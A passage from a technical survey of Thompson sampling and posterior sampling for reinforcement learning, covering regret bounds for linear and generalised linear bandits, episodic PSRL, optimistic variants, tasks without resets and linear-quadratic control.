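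In Zhang's two-action example, the highest reward is 1 under the true hypothesis and 0.5 under every other. The bonus therefore raises the odds of the true hypothesis against each of the others by a factor of exp(0.5λ) per round, even while the learner takes the uninformative action. With 10,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and λ = 0.01, the true hypothesis becomes as likely as all the others together after about 1,840 rounds. The expected loss is then about 920 even if the learner ignores every result from action 2, compared with at least 3,160 without the bonus.

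For linear bandits, Zhang proves a worst-case bound of order d√(T log T). The bonus makes sampling harder because it depends on the best action under each hypothesis, so the posterior is no longer normal. The learner can usually draw from it only approximately, by running a random walk through the possible weights. Zhang did this in a simulation with 100 features and found lower regret with the bonus than without it. But the test favoured the bonus, because the weight that made the best action good was ten prior standard deviations from zero. With an accurate prior, the bonus is unnecessary, and Zhang's Bayesian bound holds without it.

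### Clicks, counts and other nonlinear rewards

A generalised linear bandit applies an increasing function μ to the weighted sum, so the average reward is μ(x · θ⋆). Logistic bandits are one example, and they suit click probabilities. An exponential μ suits counts, such as the number of items a customer buys.

Abeille and Lazaric gave the first worst-case bound for Thompson sampling in this setting, using widened normal draws around an estimate. Jaiswal and colleagues extended the guarantee to a learner that samples from the actual tempered posterior, for a wide range of priors and reward distributions. The rate is again d^(3/2) · √T · log T. Their conditions require the curve's slope to stay above some positive number and exclude Zhang's example because its actions do not separate the hypotheses well enough.

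These bounds do not account for rare clicks being less noisy. If the best advert has a 1% click rate, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 at a 50% click rate. Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, prove a bound whose main term is proportional to this standard deviation, so that term is about five times smaller at 1% than at 50%. They also report that the two earlier proofs of such a result, from 2022 and 2024, contain errors.

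The new proof requires a warm-up phase, in which the learner takes the actions it is least certain about, regardless of their rewards. The bound on the length of this phase grows like d³ divided by the smallest variance that the model allows. With ten features and click rates as low as 1%, the bound exceeds 25 million rounds. The learner could skip the warm-up if it reweighted all its past data in every round, but that gets slower as the data accumulate. Perneczky and colleagues leave open whether a learner can skip the warm-up if it makes only updates that take little computation. They also widen the draws, so the d^(3/2) factor remains.

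### Which action sets need a modified rule

The case for modifying Thompson sampling is strongest when the learner has many features, an unreliable prior and an option that reveals nothing about the others. Such options are common. For example, a firm can choose not to make an offer, and a doctor can choose not to treat a patient. Optimism or the feel-good bonus gives the best worst-case rate in this setting, while widening the posterior gives a weaker guarantee but is simpler to compute.

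Thompson sampling needs no modification on rounded action sets, and it also works unmodified on some sets that are not rounded. For example, a bandit with unrelated arms is a linear bandit in which each action has a single feature of its own. Although this action set consists only of corners, Thompson sampling with normal priors stays within a factor of √(log N) of the minimax rate, because pulling an arm always reduces the uncertainty about that arm's weight. For most other finite lists and flat-sided regions, nobody has proved whether the unmodified rule achieves the best dependence on d. Abeille and colleagues name this as the main open problem. For randomised rules on general action sets, d^(3/2) · √T is still the benchmark, and Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) use it to judge ensembles in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*.

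Hamidi and Bayati offer a compromise for problems in which the available actions change from round to round. If the best action keeps pointing in new directions and the learner's uncertainty is similar in all directions, widening by a constant factor is enough. The learner can check the second condition from its own data by computing

√(d × largest eigenvalue of V⁻¹ / sum of its eigenvalues),

which is 1 when the uncertainty is equal in all directions and close to √d when almost all of it lies in one. Their modified rule widens the draws by a constant factor while this number is small and by the full amount when it is large. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 new random actions in each round, the number soon settled near 1, and the modified rule's regret was much closer to that of ordinary Thompson sampling than to that of the fully widened version. A firm whose adverts and customers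 keep changing is close to this case, while one with a short fixed list that includes showing nothing is closer to the trap.

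## Sampling one model per episode in an MDP

In an MDP, a learner may have to take many uninformative steps before it reaches a state where it can learn something. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) handles this by sampling a complete MDP from the posterior and following its optimal policy for a whole episode. Strens introduced the method as Bayesian DP. Osband, Van Roy and Russo named it PSRL and proved the first bound on its regret in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

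In each episode, the learner:

1. draws one MDP from the posterior, given everything it saw in earlier episodes
2. computes the best policy for that MDP by working backwards from the last step
3. follows this policy for all H steps
4. updates the posterior with the rewards and transitions it observed.

Planning in the sampled MDP takes on the order of HS²A operations. An optimistic learner may have to search a set of plausible MDPs for the most favourable one, which can take far more computation.

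### Why a draw must last the whole episode

Suppose a learner faces a row of 41 states. It starts each episode in the middle and has 20 steps, just enough to reach either end. One end gives a reward of 1, and under the prior the rewarding end is equally likely to be the left or the right. No other state gives a reward, and the learner knows exactly how its moves work.

PSRL draws one of the two ends and walks there. If the reward isn't there, it must be at the other end, so the first episode identifies the whole MDP either way. The expected regret over any number of episodes is therefore 1/2.

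If the learner instead draws again before every step and moves towards whichever end it has just drawn, each step is a coin flip, because nothing it sees along the way changes the posterior. It reaches an end only if all 20 steps go the same way, which has probability 2/2^20, or about once in 524,000 episodes. Until then it earns nothing. The two learners have the same prior and differ only in how long they keep a draw. Following a consistent plan over many steps to reach an informative state is called deep exploration.

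An episode sets a natural length for the plan. Tasks that never reset have no such length, and the next section deals with them.

### Where the regret comes from

Let M⋆ be the true MDP and M̃ the one the learner draws, with best policies π⋆ and π̃. Let V(π, M) be the expected reward from one episode of following π in M. The regret of the episode is then

V(π⋆, M⋆) − V(π̃, M⋆) = [V(π⋆, M⋆) − V(π̃, M̃)] + [V(π̃, M̃) − V(π̃, M⋆)].

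The first bracket compares the best value in the true MDP with the best value in the drawn one. Given the history, both MDPs have the same distribution, so this bracket is zero on average. The expected regret is therefore the average of the second bracket, which is the reward the learner expected from its policy minus the reward the policy earns. In the row of 41 states, a learner that draws the wrong end expects 1 and gets 0.

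We can split this difference into errors made at single steps. Write r̃ and P̃ for the drawn rewards and transition probabilities, r⋆ and P⋆ for the true ones, and Ṽₕ₊₁ for the values that the learner computed in M̃ from step h + 1 onwards. If the learner takes action a in state s at step h, the one-step error is

eₕ = r̃(s, a) − r⋆(s, a) + Σ [P̃(s′ | s, a) − P⋆(s′ | s, a)] · Ṽₕ₊₁(s′).

The difference in value at the first step equals e₁ plus the average difference in value at the second step, over the states to which the true MDP leads. The same holds at the second step, and so on to the end of the episode. Hence

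expected regret of the episode = E[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H],

along the path that the learner really takes.

This avoids the gap in Strens's convergence argument, which required the learner to keep returning to every state-action pair that could matter. Only the pairs that the learner visits add to this sum, and it learns more about them with each visit. But the first bracket is zero only on average over the prior. On a particular MDP, the draws may keep underestimating the value of the best policy, which keeps the bracket positive.

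### From S to √S

Osband and colleagues bounded the one-step errors with a confidence set. After n visits to a pair, the errors in its estimated next-state probabilities add up to at most about √(S/n), ignoring logarithms. The true MDP meets this condition for every pair with high probability. The drawn MDP meets it with the same probability, because the condition depends only on the history. Future values are at most H, so each one-step error is of order H√(S/n). Summing 1/√n over all T = HK steps gives at most about √(SAT), and the total is

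Bayesian regret = Õ(HS√(AT)) = Õ(S√(AH³K)).

The bound holds for any prior, but its constants are large. The paper tests PSRL on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which swimming left always works and swimming right, against the current, often fails. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL lost an average of 69 units of reward, while UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar bound, lost 1,260. With the constants in the proof, the bound for a problem of this size is about 318,000, although no learner can lose more than 10,000. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 16.5 million steps. The theorem also does not strictly cover RiverSwim, because it is a fixed problem and not a draw from the prior.

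Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, explain why UCRL2 did so much worse. Suppose an episode leads at random to one of 100 states, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. The learner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. After 1,000 episodes it has seen each state about ten times, and under the prior in their experiments, its belief about each reward has a standard deviation of 0.3. UCRL2 assumes that all 100 rewards are at the top of their ranges. Even if each range extended only one standard deviation, UCRL2 would overestimate the average reward by 0.3. PSRL draws the rewards independently, so high and low draws largely cancel, and the drawn average has a standard deviation of only 0.03. This is smaller than UCRL2's overestimate by a factor of √100, or √S in general, where S is the number of states.

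A similar factor separates the 2013 bound from the best possible one. Suppose the learner has visited a state-action pair 100 times and there are 100 equally likely next states. Its estimate of the probability of landing in some fixed half of them is off by about 0.05. But if we choose the set after seeing the data, picking the states that came up too often, the estimate is too high by about 0.37. The confidence set in the 2013 proof allows for this larger error because the learner's future values might be high in exactly the states whose probabilities it overestimates.

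Osband and Van Roy showed that this precaution is unnecessary under independent Dirichlet priors. For fixed future values between 0 and H, the drawn expectation is no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance H²/n, where n is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, and the number of states does not appear in this variance. They then argued that the dependence of the future values on the draw does not worsen the bound, and obtained a bound of order H√(SAT), or √(SAH³K), which is smaller by a factor of √S.

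They suspected that the true rate was lower still, by a factor of √H, and tested this on chains with N states and N steps per episode. The 2013 bound, which UCRL2 shares, predicts that the number of episodes needed for learning grows like N⁵. The 2017 bound predicts N⁴, and the conjecture N³. On chains of up to 100 states, measured learning times grew like N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for a variant of PSRL that adds normal noise to the values, and N³ for PSRL itself. Doubling the chain's length multiplied the learning time by about 32 for UCRL2 and about 8 for PSRL.

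The 2017 paper also proves that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows a standard pattern. This result did not settle the conjecture. The optimistic algorithm UCBVI reaches the minimax rate, but its proof does not fit the pattern because its value estimates need not be the values of any single MDP.

### The information ratio in an MDP

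The information ratio gives another way to bound the regret. Identifying an MDP drawn from a continuous prior exactly takes infinitely many bits, so the proof has to work with a coarser approximation of the MDP, as Dong and Van Roy's proof did for bandits with many actions. In 2022, Botao Hao and Tor Lattimore grouped similar MDPs and replaced each group with a single surrogate MDP, but their proof that suitable surrogates exist was wrong. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) repaired the proof by choosing each surrogate as the solution of an optimisation problem. It also gave a counterexample to part of the earlier analysis of linear MDPs.

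Their bound for S states and A actions is of order λH√(SAK). The value diameter λ measures how much the best achievable future reward differs from state to state. It is at most H + 1, and if the learner can get from any state to any other in D steps, it is at most D + 1. When D is small, a wrong move loses little reward because the learner can soon get back. With H = 100 and D = 3, λ is at most 4, and the bound is smaller than the minimax rate of √(SAH³K) by a factor of at least 2.5. This is possible because the minimax rate describes the hardest MDPs, and these are easier. In the worst case λ is close to H, and the bound exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of about √H.

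The result has demanding conditions. Rewards and transitions must be independent under the prior, and so must the different steps of an episode. The posterior must also converge on the truth, and the bound holds only once K exceeds a threshold that depends on the prior.

### The minimax rate under any prior

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, September 2026) removed all these conditions. It proved that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithms and an additive term, for any prior, including those in which any reward or transition probability may depend on any other. This matters in practice because real beliefs are rarely independent. For example, a doctor who learns that a drug speeds recovery in mild cases will expect it to help in moderate ones.

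Goo and Hong's bound covers a harder problem than the 2017 bound, though the formulas look alike. They let the transition probabilities differ from step to step within an episode, so the learner has H times as many to estimate. This raises the minimax rate from √(SAH²K) to √(SAH³K).

| Result | Transition probabilities | Prior | Bayesian regret | Excess over the minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
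| Osband and colleagues | Same at every step | Any | S√(AH³K) | √(SH) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Same at every step | Independent Dirichlet | √(SAH³K) | √H |
| Moradipari and colleagues | May change with the step | Independent steps, with further conditions | λH√(SAK), for large K | Up to √H |
| Goo and Hong | May change with the step | Any | √(SAH³K) | None |

A general prior makes the analysis difficult because one draw determines both the transition probabilities and the future values. A draw that exaggerates the chance of reaching some state may also exaggerate that state's value. The errors then add up, as they did when we chose the set of states after seeing the data.

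Goo and Hong separate the two effects by inserting the observed frequencies p̂ between the drawn and true probabilities. At any pair the learner visits, the transition part of the one-step error is

(P̃ − P⋆) · Ṽ = (P̃ − p̂) · Ṽ + (p̂ − P⋆) · V⋆ + (p̂ − P⋆) · (Ṽ − V⋆),

where V⋆ holds the optimal future values in the true MDP and the dot means a sum over next states.

The term (p̂ − P⋆) · V⋆ is easy to bound. V⋆ does not depend on the data, so this is the ordinary error of an average, of order √(variance/n) after n visits. We can also bound (P̃ − p̂) · Ṽ, even though the learner draws P̃ and Ṽ together and they are not independent. For any candidate MDP, we can compare the average of its value function under its own transition probabilities with the average under the observed transitions. For the true MDP, these averages are close with high probability. The drawn MDP has the same distribution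 as the true one given the history, so its averages are close with the same probability.

The remaining term, (p̂ − P⋆) · (Ṽ − V⋆), is the mismatch. Here the vector Ṽ − V⋆ depends on the data, so Goo and Hong bound each next-state probability separately, which introduces the extra factor of √S. The rest of the proof shows that this factor does not appear in the leading term.

Without the mismatch, the errors would be of order √(variance/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their total is at most

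√(sum of the variances × sum of 1/n).

There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and for each one the terms 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about log K, so the sum of 1/n is about HSA log K. The variances of the steps in an episode add up to at most order H², because together they make up the variance of the episode's total reward, and that total is never more than H. A patient who has already relapsed, for example, cannot lose the same reward again two steps later. Over K episodes, the variances add up to order H²K. Multiplying this by HSA and taking the square root gives √(SAH³K), ignoring the log factor. Osband and Van Roy's proof has an extra √H because it bounds each step's variance separately. A single step can change the expected future reward by up to H, so its variance can be of order H², and adding that maximum over H steps gives H³ per episode.

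If we treated the variance of Ṽ − V⋆ in the same way, the mismatch would contribute √S times this amount and bring back the 2013 rate. Goo and Hong use the fact that the drawn and true values nearly agree once the model is good. They prove that the variance of the difference, summed over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of that episode's one-step errors and regret. If R stands for the total of these over all episodes, the mismatch contributes about √(S²AH² · R). For any c, √(cR) is at most R/2 + c/2, so

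R ≤ main term + R/2 + c/2, and hence R ≤ 2 × main term + c,

with c of order S²AH². The mismatch therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret and does not multiply it.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, that fixed amount is the larger term until K exceeds S³AH, which is 800,000 episodes for a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode. The theorem establishes how regret grows in the long run, but it gives hardly any guarantee for a learner with a few thousand episodes.

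Goo and Hong extend the proof to linear-mixture MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions with d unknown weights. For example, an engineer might have several simulators of a machine and believe that some mixture of them is accurate. The bound is d√(H³K), which matches the minimax rate and does not depend on the number of states, but the proof requires the rewards to be known. Both theorems also assume exact posterior draws and exact planning. When a prior links many parts of the MDP, it usually can't be updated simply by counting. Exact draws are therefore hardest to get under the priors for which this theorem improves most on earlier bounds.

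### On one fixed MDP

None of these results limits the regret on the hardest MDP. According to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026), nobody had proved a worst-case bound for unmodified PSRL as of October 2026. No such bound can hold for every prior. An MDP with one state and one step is a bandit, and in that setting the doctor whose prior almost ruled out the better drug loses thousands of cures. Whether PSRL has a worst-case bound with a vague prior, such as a uniform Dirichlet for every state-action pair, is still an open question.

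The Bayesian bounds do give a weaker guarantee. Osband and colleagues point out that the expected regret on any family of MDPs is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the family's prior probability, so a family with a prior probability of one in a thousand has a bound a thousand times larger. Under a continuous prior, every single MDP has probability zero, so the argument gives no bound for an individual MDP. The chain experiments are more encouraging, because PSRL learned the best policy in every run even though Osband and Van Roy chose the chains to be as difficult as possible and gave it a vague prior.

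The proof fails on a fixed MDP for the same reason as in linear bandits, because the sampled models may keep underestimating the value of the best policy. The known remedies are also similar and force some of the samples to be optimistic about that value.

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, proved the first worst-case bound for an algorithm of this type, in tasks without episodes. For state-action pairs it has tried often, the algorithm takes about S draws from a widened posterior and keeps the most favourable one. For pairs it has rarely tried, it mixes the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution and adds a bonus. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, translate the bound to episodes as H²S√(AK), which exceeds the minimax rate by a factor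 of √(SH). Agrawal and Jia first announced a bound smaller by a factor of √S, but later acknowledged a mistake in its proof.

Tiapkin and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm called OPSRL, which changes PSRL in three ways:

- The prior contains an imaginary state that pays more than any real one, and the learner starts by believing that every untried action leads there.
- The learner divides all its counts by a number that grows logarithmically with the size of the problem, which widens the posterior.
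- It takes several draws for each pair and step, and plans with whichever gives the highest value.

The number of draws also grows only logarithmically. With 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 1% tolerance for failure, it is about 270. If each draw has an 8% chance of being optimistic, the probability that none of the 270 is optimistic is less than one in a billion, which keeps the total chance of failure across all state-action pairs, steps and episodes below 1%. With high probability, the regret on any MDP is then of order √(SAH³K), plus a fixed term of order S²AH³.

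This is the minimax rate, so optimistic sampling has the guarantee that PSRL lacks, but it may not be the better choice in practice. OPSRL assumes the most favourable draw at every state-action pair at once, and Osband and Van Roy blamed this kind of simultaneous optimism for UCRL2's slow learning. Moradipari and colleagues note that ordinary PSRL did better than both OPSRL and UCBVI in Tiapkin and colleagues' own experiments.

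### Using draws only to decide when to explore

Boone and colleagues change a different part of the algorithm. PSRL explores by following the best policy for the MDP it has drawn, but that policy may be a poor way to collect information. An MDP can have the same problem as the convex bandit with a million corners, where Thompson sampling never took the informative actions because none of them was best under any hypothesis.

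Their variant, π₀-PSRL, uses the posterior draw only to test whether the learner has enough evidence. In each episode, the learner computes the best policy for the observed frequencies and the best policy for one posterior draw. If the drawn policy is also optimal under the observed frequencies, the learner treats the evidence as sufficient and follows the first policy. If not, it follows a fixed exploration policy π₀, which the user chose in advance and which has some chance of trying every pair. A small amount of forced exploration keeps the proof simple.

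On a fixed MDP with a single best policy, the regret of this algorithm grows like C log K. The constant C is the regret of one episode of π₀ divided by the average evidence that such an episode gives against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. The relevant alternatives are MDPs that agree with the true one wherever the best policy goes but have a different best policy. A learner that only exploits would never discover that it was in one of them. C therefore corresponds to the gap divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the Lai–Robbins bound.

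In a bandit with success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the regret depends heavily on π₀. If π₀ picks each arm equally often, an exploration round loses 0.2 on average and gives about 0.0068 units of evidence against the hypothesis that the middle arm is best. The regret then grows like 29 log K, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins bound of 5.8 log K. To match that bound, π₀ would have to try the middle arm about 27 times as often as the worst one, and choosing that ratio requires knowing the success rates.

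In experiments on several difficult MDPs, Boone and colleagues found that π₀-PSRL could greatly outperform PSRL, but only with the right exploration policy. Their proof also allows for some episodes in which the learner exploits the wrong policy. The number of these episodes stays finite as K grows, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of states. Whether a practical algorithm can learn the best exploration policy while running is an open problem.

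### Continuous states

Bounds that contain S are useless for a robot arm, whose joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. For such problems, Osband and Van Roy bounded PSRL's regret in 2014 using the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations the learner may need before it can predict the rest. Their bound also contains a factor for how sharply the future value can change with the state. Moradipari and colleagues warn that this factor may grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, if a system doubles small differences at every step, a tiny error in the state grows about a million-fold in 20 steps.

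*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this factor. In the paper's model, the next state is an unknown function f of the current state and action, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The prior on f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the values of f at two points are correlated, and so how smooth f is likely to be. Before each episode, the learner draws a whole function from the posterior and follows the best policy for it.

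The regret again reduces to one-step errors. Suppose the drawn and true functions predict next states a distance ε apart. If ε is small compared with the noise level σ, the noise makes the two distributions of next states almost the same, so the expected future reward can differ by at most about Hε/σ times the largest reward, however sharply the value changes from state to state. The bound grows without limit as σ shrinks, so it is weakest for precise machines, which have little noise.

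Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the state could be anywhere. If the learner visited states that were all far apart, an observation at one would give no information about f at the others, and the regret bound would grow in proportion to T. Flynn and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the states stay within a radius of order √(log T) of the origin. This is because, if the current state lies within a distance R of the origin, the next one depends on how large f can get within that distance, and the maximum of a Gaussian process grows only like √(log R).

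Their final bound is

Bayesian regret = Õ(H√(γT)),

where γ is the information that T observed transitions give about f on average. Most earlier bounds for this model were proportional to the information gain itself, not its square root. The difference matters most for rough functions, about which the learner never stops finding out more. If the information gain grows like √T, a bound of order γ√T grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing, but √(γT) grows only like T^(3/4). The new bound also allows rougher kernels than earlier proofs did, one of which required the kernel to be four times differentiable. In simulations with four different priors, regret grew more slowly than T under all of them and was lower under the smoother ones.

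The theorem assumes that the reward function and the noise level are known, that f is drawn from the prior, and that the learner can compute the best policy for any function it draws. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because no general method finds the best policy exactly when f is a nonlinear function of continuous states. Practical versions of PSRL therefore have to approximate the best policy, even when they can draw from the exact posterior.

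## Learning without resets

Many tasks never reset. A heating system runs all winter, and a chronic illness needs treatment for life. In an episodic task, each reset undoes the effects of the learner's mistakes and marks when to draw a new model. Without resets, those effects can be permanent, and the learner must decide how long to follow each sampled model before drawing another.

The benchmark for tasks without resets is J⋆, the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve. Regret after T steps is T · J⋆ minus the total reward the learner received.

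### One-way doors

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes a task called "heaven and hell", in which the learner chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state that never gives any reward, and the learner can't leave either state. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps. With a reset every 20 steps, a wrong first choice would lose at most 20 units of reward in total.

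Caution does not prevent a learner from losing reward in proportion to the number of steps, T. Suppose the learner can wait for a reward of 1/2 per step, or go through a door to a state it can never leave, which gives a reward of either 1 on every step or 0 on every step. Let f be the expected share of the T steps that it spends behind the door. Waiting reveals nothing about the door, so f is the same in both cases. The expected loss is fT/2 if the door is bad and (1 − f)T/2 if it is good. These add up to T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more. Thompson sampling eventually goes through the door. If it gives the door a 1% chance of being good, there is a 99% chance that it goes through within 459 draws.

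Regret bounds for tasks without resets therefore hold only for certain classes of MDPs. In a communicating MDP, the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy. The diameter D is the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy.

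For example, a delivery robot starts in a packing crate and then moves between a warehouse and a charging station. The robot cannot return to the crate, so the MDP is not communicating. It is still weakly communicating if the robot leaves the crate under every policy. If the robot can also fall down a lift shaft and stay there, the MDP is not even weakly communicating.

In a weakly communicating MDP, J⋆ is the same from every state, so an agent in a bad position loses only a limited amount of future reward. The most it can lose is the gap in future reward between the best and worst states. This is the value diameter λ from the previous section, usually called the span in this setting. In a row of six states where only one end gives a reward of 1 per step, λ is 5 if every move works and 10 if half the moves fail. Guarantees without episodes generally need some condition of this kind, as *No-Regret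 Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes, and the bounds often grow with λ or D.

### When to draw again

Drawing a new model at fixed intervals is risky. If the interval is too short, the learner never completes a plan. Even with a suitable interval, each switch can reduce total reward by up to about λ, because the old policy may have left the learner in a bad state for the new one. If the learner switches every 100 steps, a regret bound that allows for this loss at each switch grows in proportion to T.

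Without resets, optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 keep a policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. With S states and A actions, this happens only about SA log T times in T steps. In 2015 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári used the same rule in a version of PSRL called Lazy PSRL and published a regret bound for it. Osband and Van Roy showed in a note that the proof was wrong.

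Let J̃ be the best average reward in the drawn MDP. Given the history at the start of an episode, J̃ and J⋆ have the same distribution, so J⋆ − J̃ is zero on average. Over an episode of L steps, however, the proof needs

E[L · (J⋆ − J̃)] = 0.

The episode length L depends on what happens during the episode, and therefore on both the true MDP and the drawn policy. If episodes last longer when J̃ is below J⋆, the errors no longer cancel. Optimistic algorithms avoid this problem because their J̃ is almost never below J⋆, so the product L(J⋆ − J̃) is almost never positive, whatever L is.

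The note's counterexample has one state and one action, and the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. An episode ends when the total reward reaches 1 or after 1,000 steps. With probability 1/4, the reward is 1 but the learner draws 0, and the error lasts one step. With probability 1/4, the reward is 0 but the learner draws 1, and the error lasts 1,000 steps. Over the first 1,000 steps, the total drawn reward therefore exceeds the total true reward by 249.75 on average, but the proof requires this average difference to be zero.

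This learner has no regret because it has only one action. The example refutes a step in the proof, and Osband and Van Roy suggested treating the theorem as a conjecture.

### Limiting how fast episodes grow

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an extra stopping rule. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE), draws a new model as soon as one of two things happens:

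- the current episode is one step longer than the previous one
- the number of visits to some state-action pair has more than doubled since the episode began.

The proof counts costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. Let c̃ and c⋆ be the lowest average costs in the drawn and true MDPs, and Lₖ the length of episode k. Since Lₖ is at most Lₖ₋₁ + 1 and costs are never negative,

E[Lₖ · c̃] ≤ E[(Lₖ₋₁ + 1) · c̃] = E[(Lₖ₋₁ + 1) · c⋆].

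The equality holds because the learner has already observed Lₖ₋₁ when it draws the model. The extra 1 adds at most one unit of regret per episode. In the one-state example, the first episode could last at most two steps.

There are few enough episodes for this to be cheap. If only the length rule applied, episodes would last 2, 3, 4 steps and so on, and T steps would contain about √(2T) of them. The doubling rule can cut an episode short, after which the lengths have to grow again. Allowing for this, Ouyang and colleagues prove that there are at most √(2SAT log T) episodes. Each switch costs at most λ, and the errors in the transition probabilities add a term like the one in the 2013 episodic bound, with λ in place of the horizon:

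Bayesian regret ≤ (λ + 1)√(2SAT log T) + 49λS√(AT log(AT)).

The bound holds for any prior on weakly communicating MDPs whose span is at most λ, and the learner needs to know neither λ nor T. The constants are again large. With six states and two actions, the bound falls below T only after about 2.8 million steps, even if λ is 1. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved in 2010 that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(DSAT) on all MDPs with diameter D. The bound's growth with T is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the factor S may be too large.

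In simulations of 100,000 steps on RiverSwim without resets, Ouyang and colleagues found that TSDE had much lower regret than both UCRL2 and Lazy PSRL. Lazy PSRL also uses the doubling rule, so the comparison suggests that TSDE's limit on episode length is useful in practice as well as in the proof. Another algorithm, which draws a new model whenever it returns to a chosen state, did slightly better than TSDE when that state was the starting state, but much worse when it was the third state. A learner facing an unknown MDP cannot tell which state to choose.

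### Drawing at random times

Visit counts don't help a learner that uses a camera, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) replaces both stopping rules with a random one. At each step, the learner draws a new model with probability 1 − γ. Until the next draw, it follows the policy that is best for that model when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's.

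The two uses of γ are consistent because an episode lasts at least h more steps with probability γ^h, so a policy's expected total reward until the next draw equals its discounted value. The coin also removes the difficulty with L, because its tosses are independent of the data and of both MDPs.

If γ stays fixed, the regret per step may not fall to zero. Xu and colleagues set the average episode length, 1/(1 − γ), to √(T/(SA)). With six states, two actions and 100,000 steps, the learner draws a new model about every 91 steps. If it does not know T, it can lengthen the episodes each time the total number of steps doubles. The Bayesian regret is then of order τS√(AT), up to logarithms, where τ bounds the difference between the optimal policy's expected total reward over any number of steps and that number times J⋆. The rate is the same as TSDE's, with τ in place of λ. On RiverSwim the two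 algorithms did about equally well.

### Linear systems, where a bad draw can be unstable

In the MDPs above, a bad step loses at most 1. Many control problems have no such limit. Consider a machine whose state x should stay near zero and follows

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + b · uₜ + noise,

where u is the control. Each step costs a weighted sum of x² and u². In general x has n components, u has p, and a and b are matrices. The best controller sets u to a fixed multiple of x, which the learner can compute if it knows a and b. This is the linear-quadratic control problem. Thompson sampling draws values ã and b̃ and uses the best controller for them.

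Suppose the cost function puts very little weight on the control u. The best controller then brings the predicted next state to zero by choosing u = −(ã/b̃)x. If the true values are a = 1.1 and b = 1, and the learner draws ã = 1.1 and b̃ = 0.5, it applies twice as much control as it should. The next state is 1.1x − 2.2x = −1.1x, so the state switches sign and grows by 10% at every step. After 50 steps it is 117 times as large, and the cost per step is almost 14,000 times as high.

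Frequent switching can do the same damage even when every controller is safe on its own. Suppose one controller turns the state (x, y) into (x/2 + 10y, y/2), and another turns it into (x/2, 10x + y/2). Either one, used alone, eventually brings the state to zero. The state soon grows about tenfold per step if the learner alternates between them at every step, but it shrinks if the learner keeps each one for at least eight steps.

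Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain (2017), in *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling*, proved a Bayesian regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for a version of TSDE. They assume that the best controller for any system the prior allows also stabilises the true system. This is restrictive, since in the example with a = 1.1 the prior would have to fix b to within a factor of about 1.9. According to Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues (2021), in *A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems*, the 2017 analysis also required each of these controllers to shrink the state at every step. They removed this condition by giving every episode a minimum length, and obtained a bound of order (n + p)√(nT).

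A Bayesian bound and a worst-case bound are harder to compare here than in an MDP. Worst-case bounds in this field usually hold only with high probability, and they don't limit the expected cost because the cost in the remaining runs has no upper limit. A Bayesian bound limits the average over the prior, which does not give a high-probability bound for each system.

The worst-case proofs again rely on frequent optimistic draws, which conflicts with the need to switch rarely. Because of this conflict, Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, could prove only a regret bound of order T^(2/3). A year later they reached √T for systems with a single state variable. Kargin, Lale and colleagues (2022), in *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, extended this rate to any number of variables by proving that a widened draw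 is optimistic with at least a constant probability. Their algorithm keeps each controller for a fixed number of steps and rejects draws outside a known set of systems that some controller can stabilise. Early on, it also adds random noise to the control to gather enough data to rule out unstable controllers.

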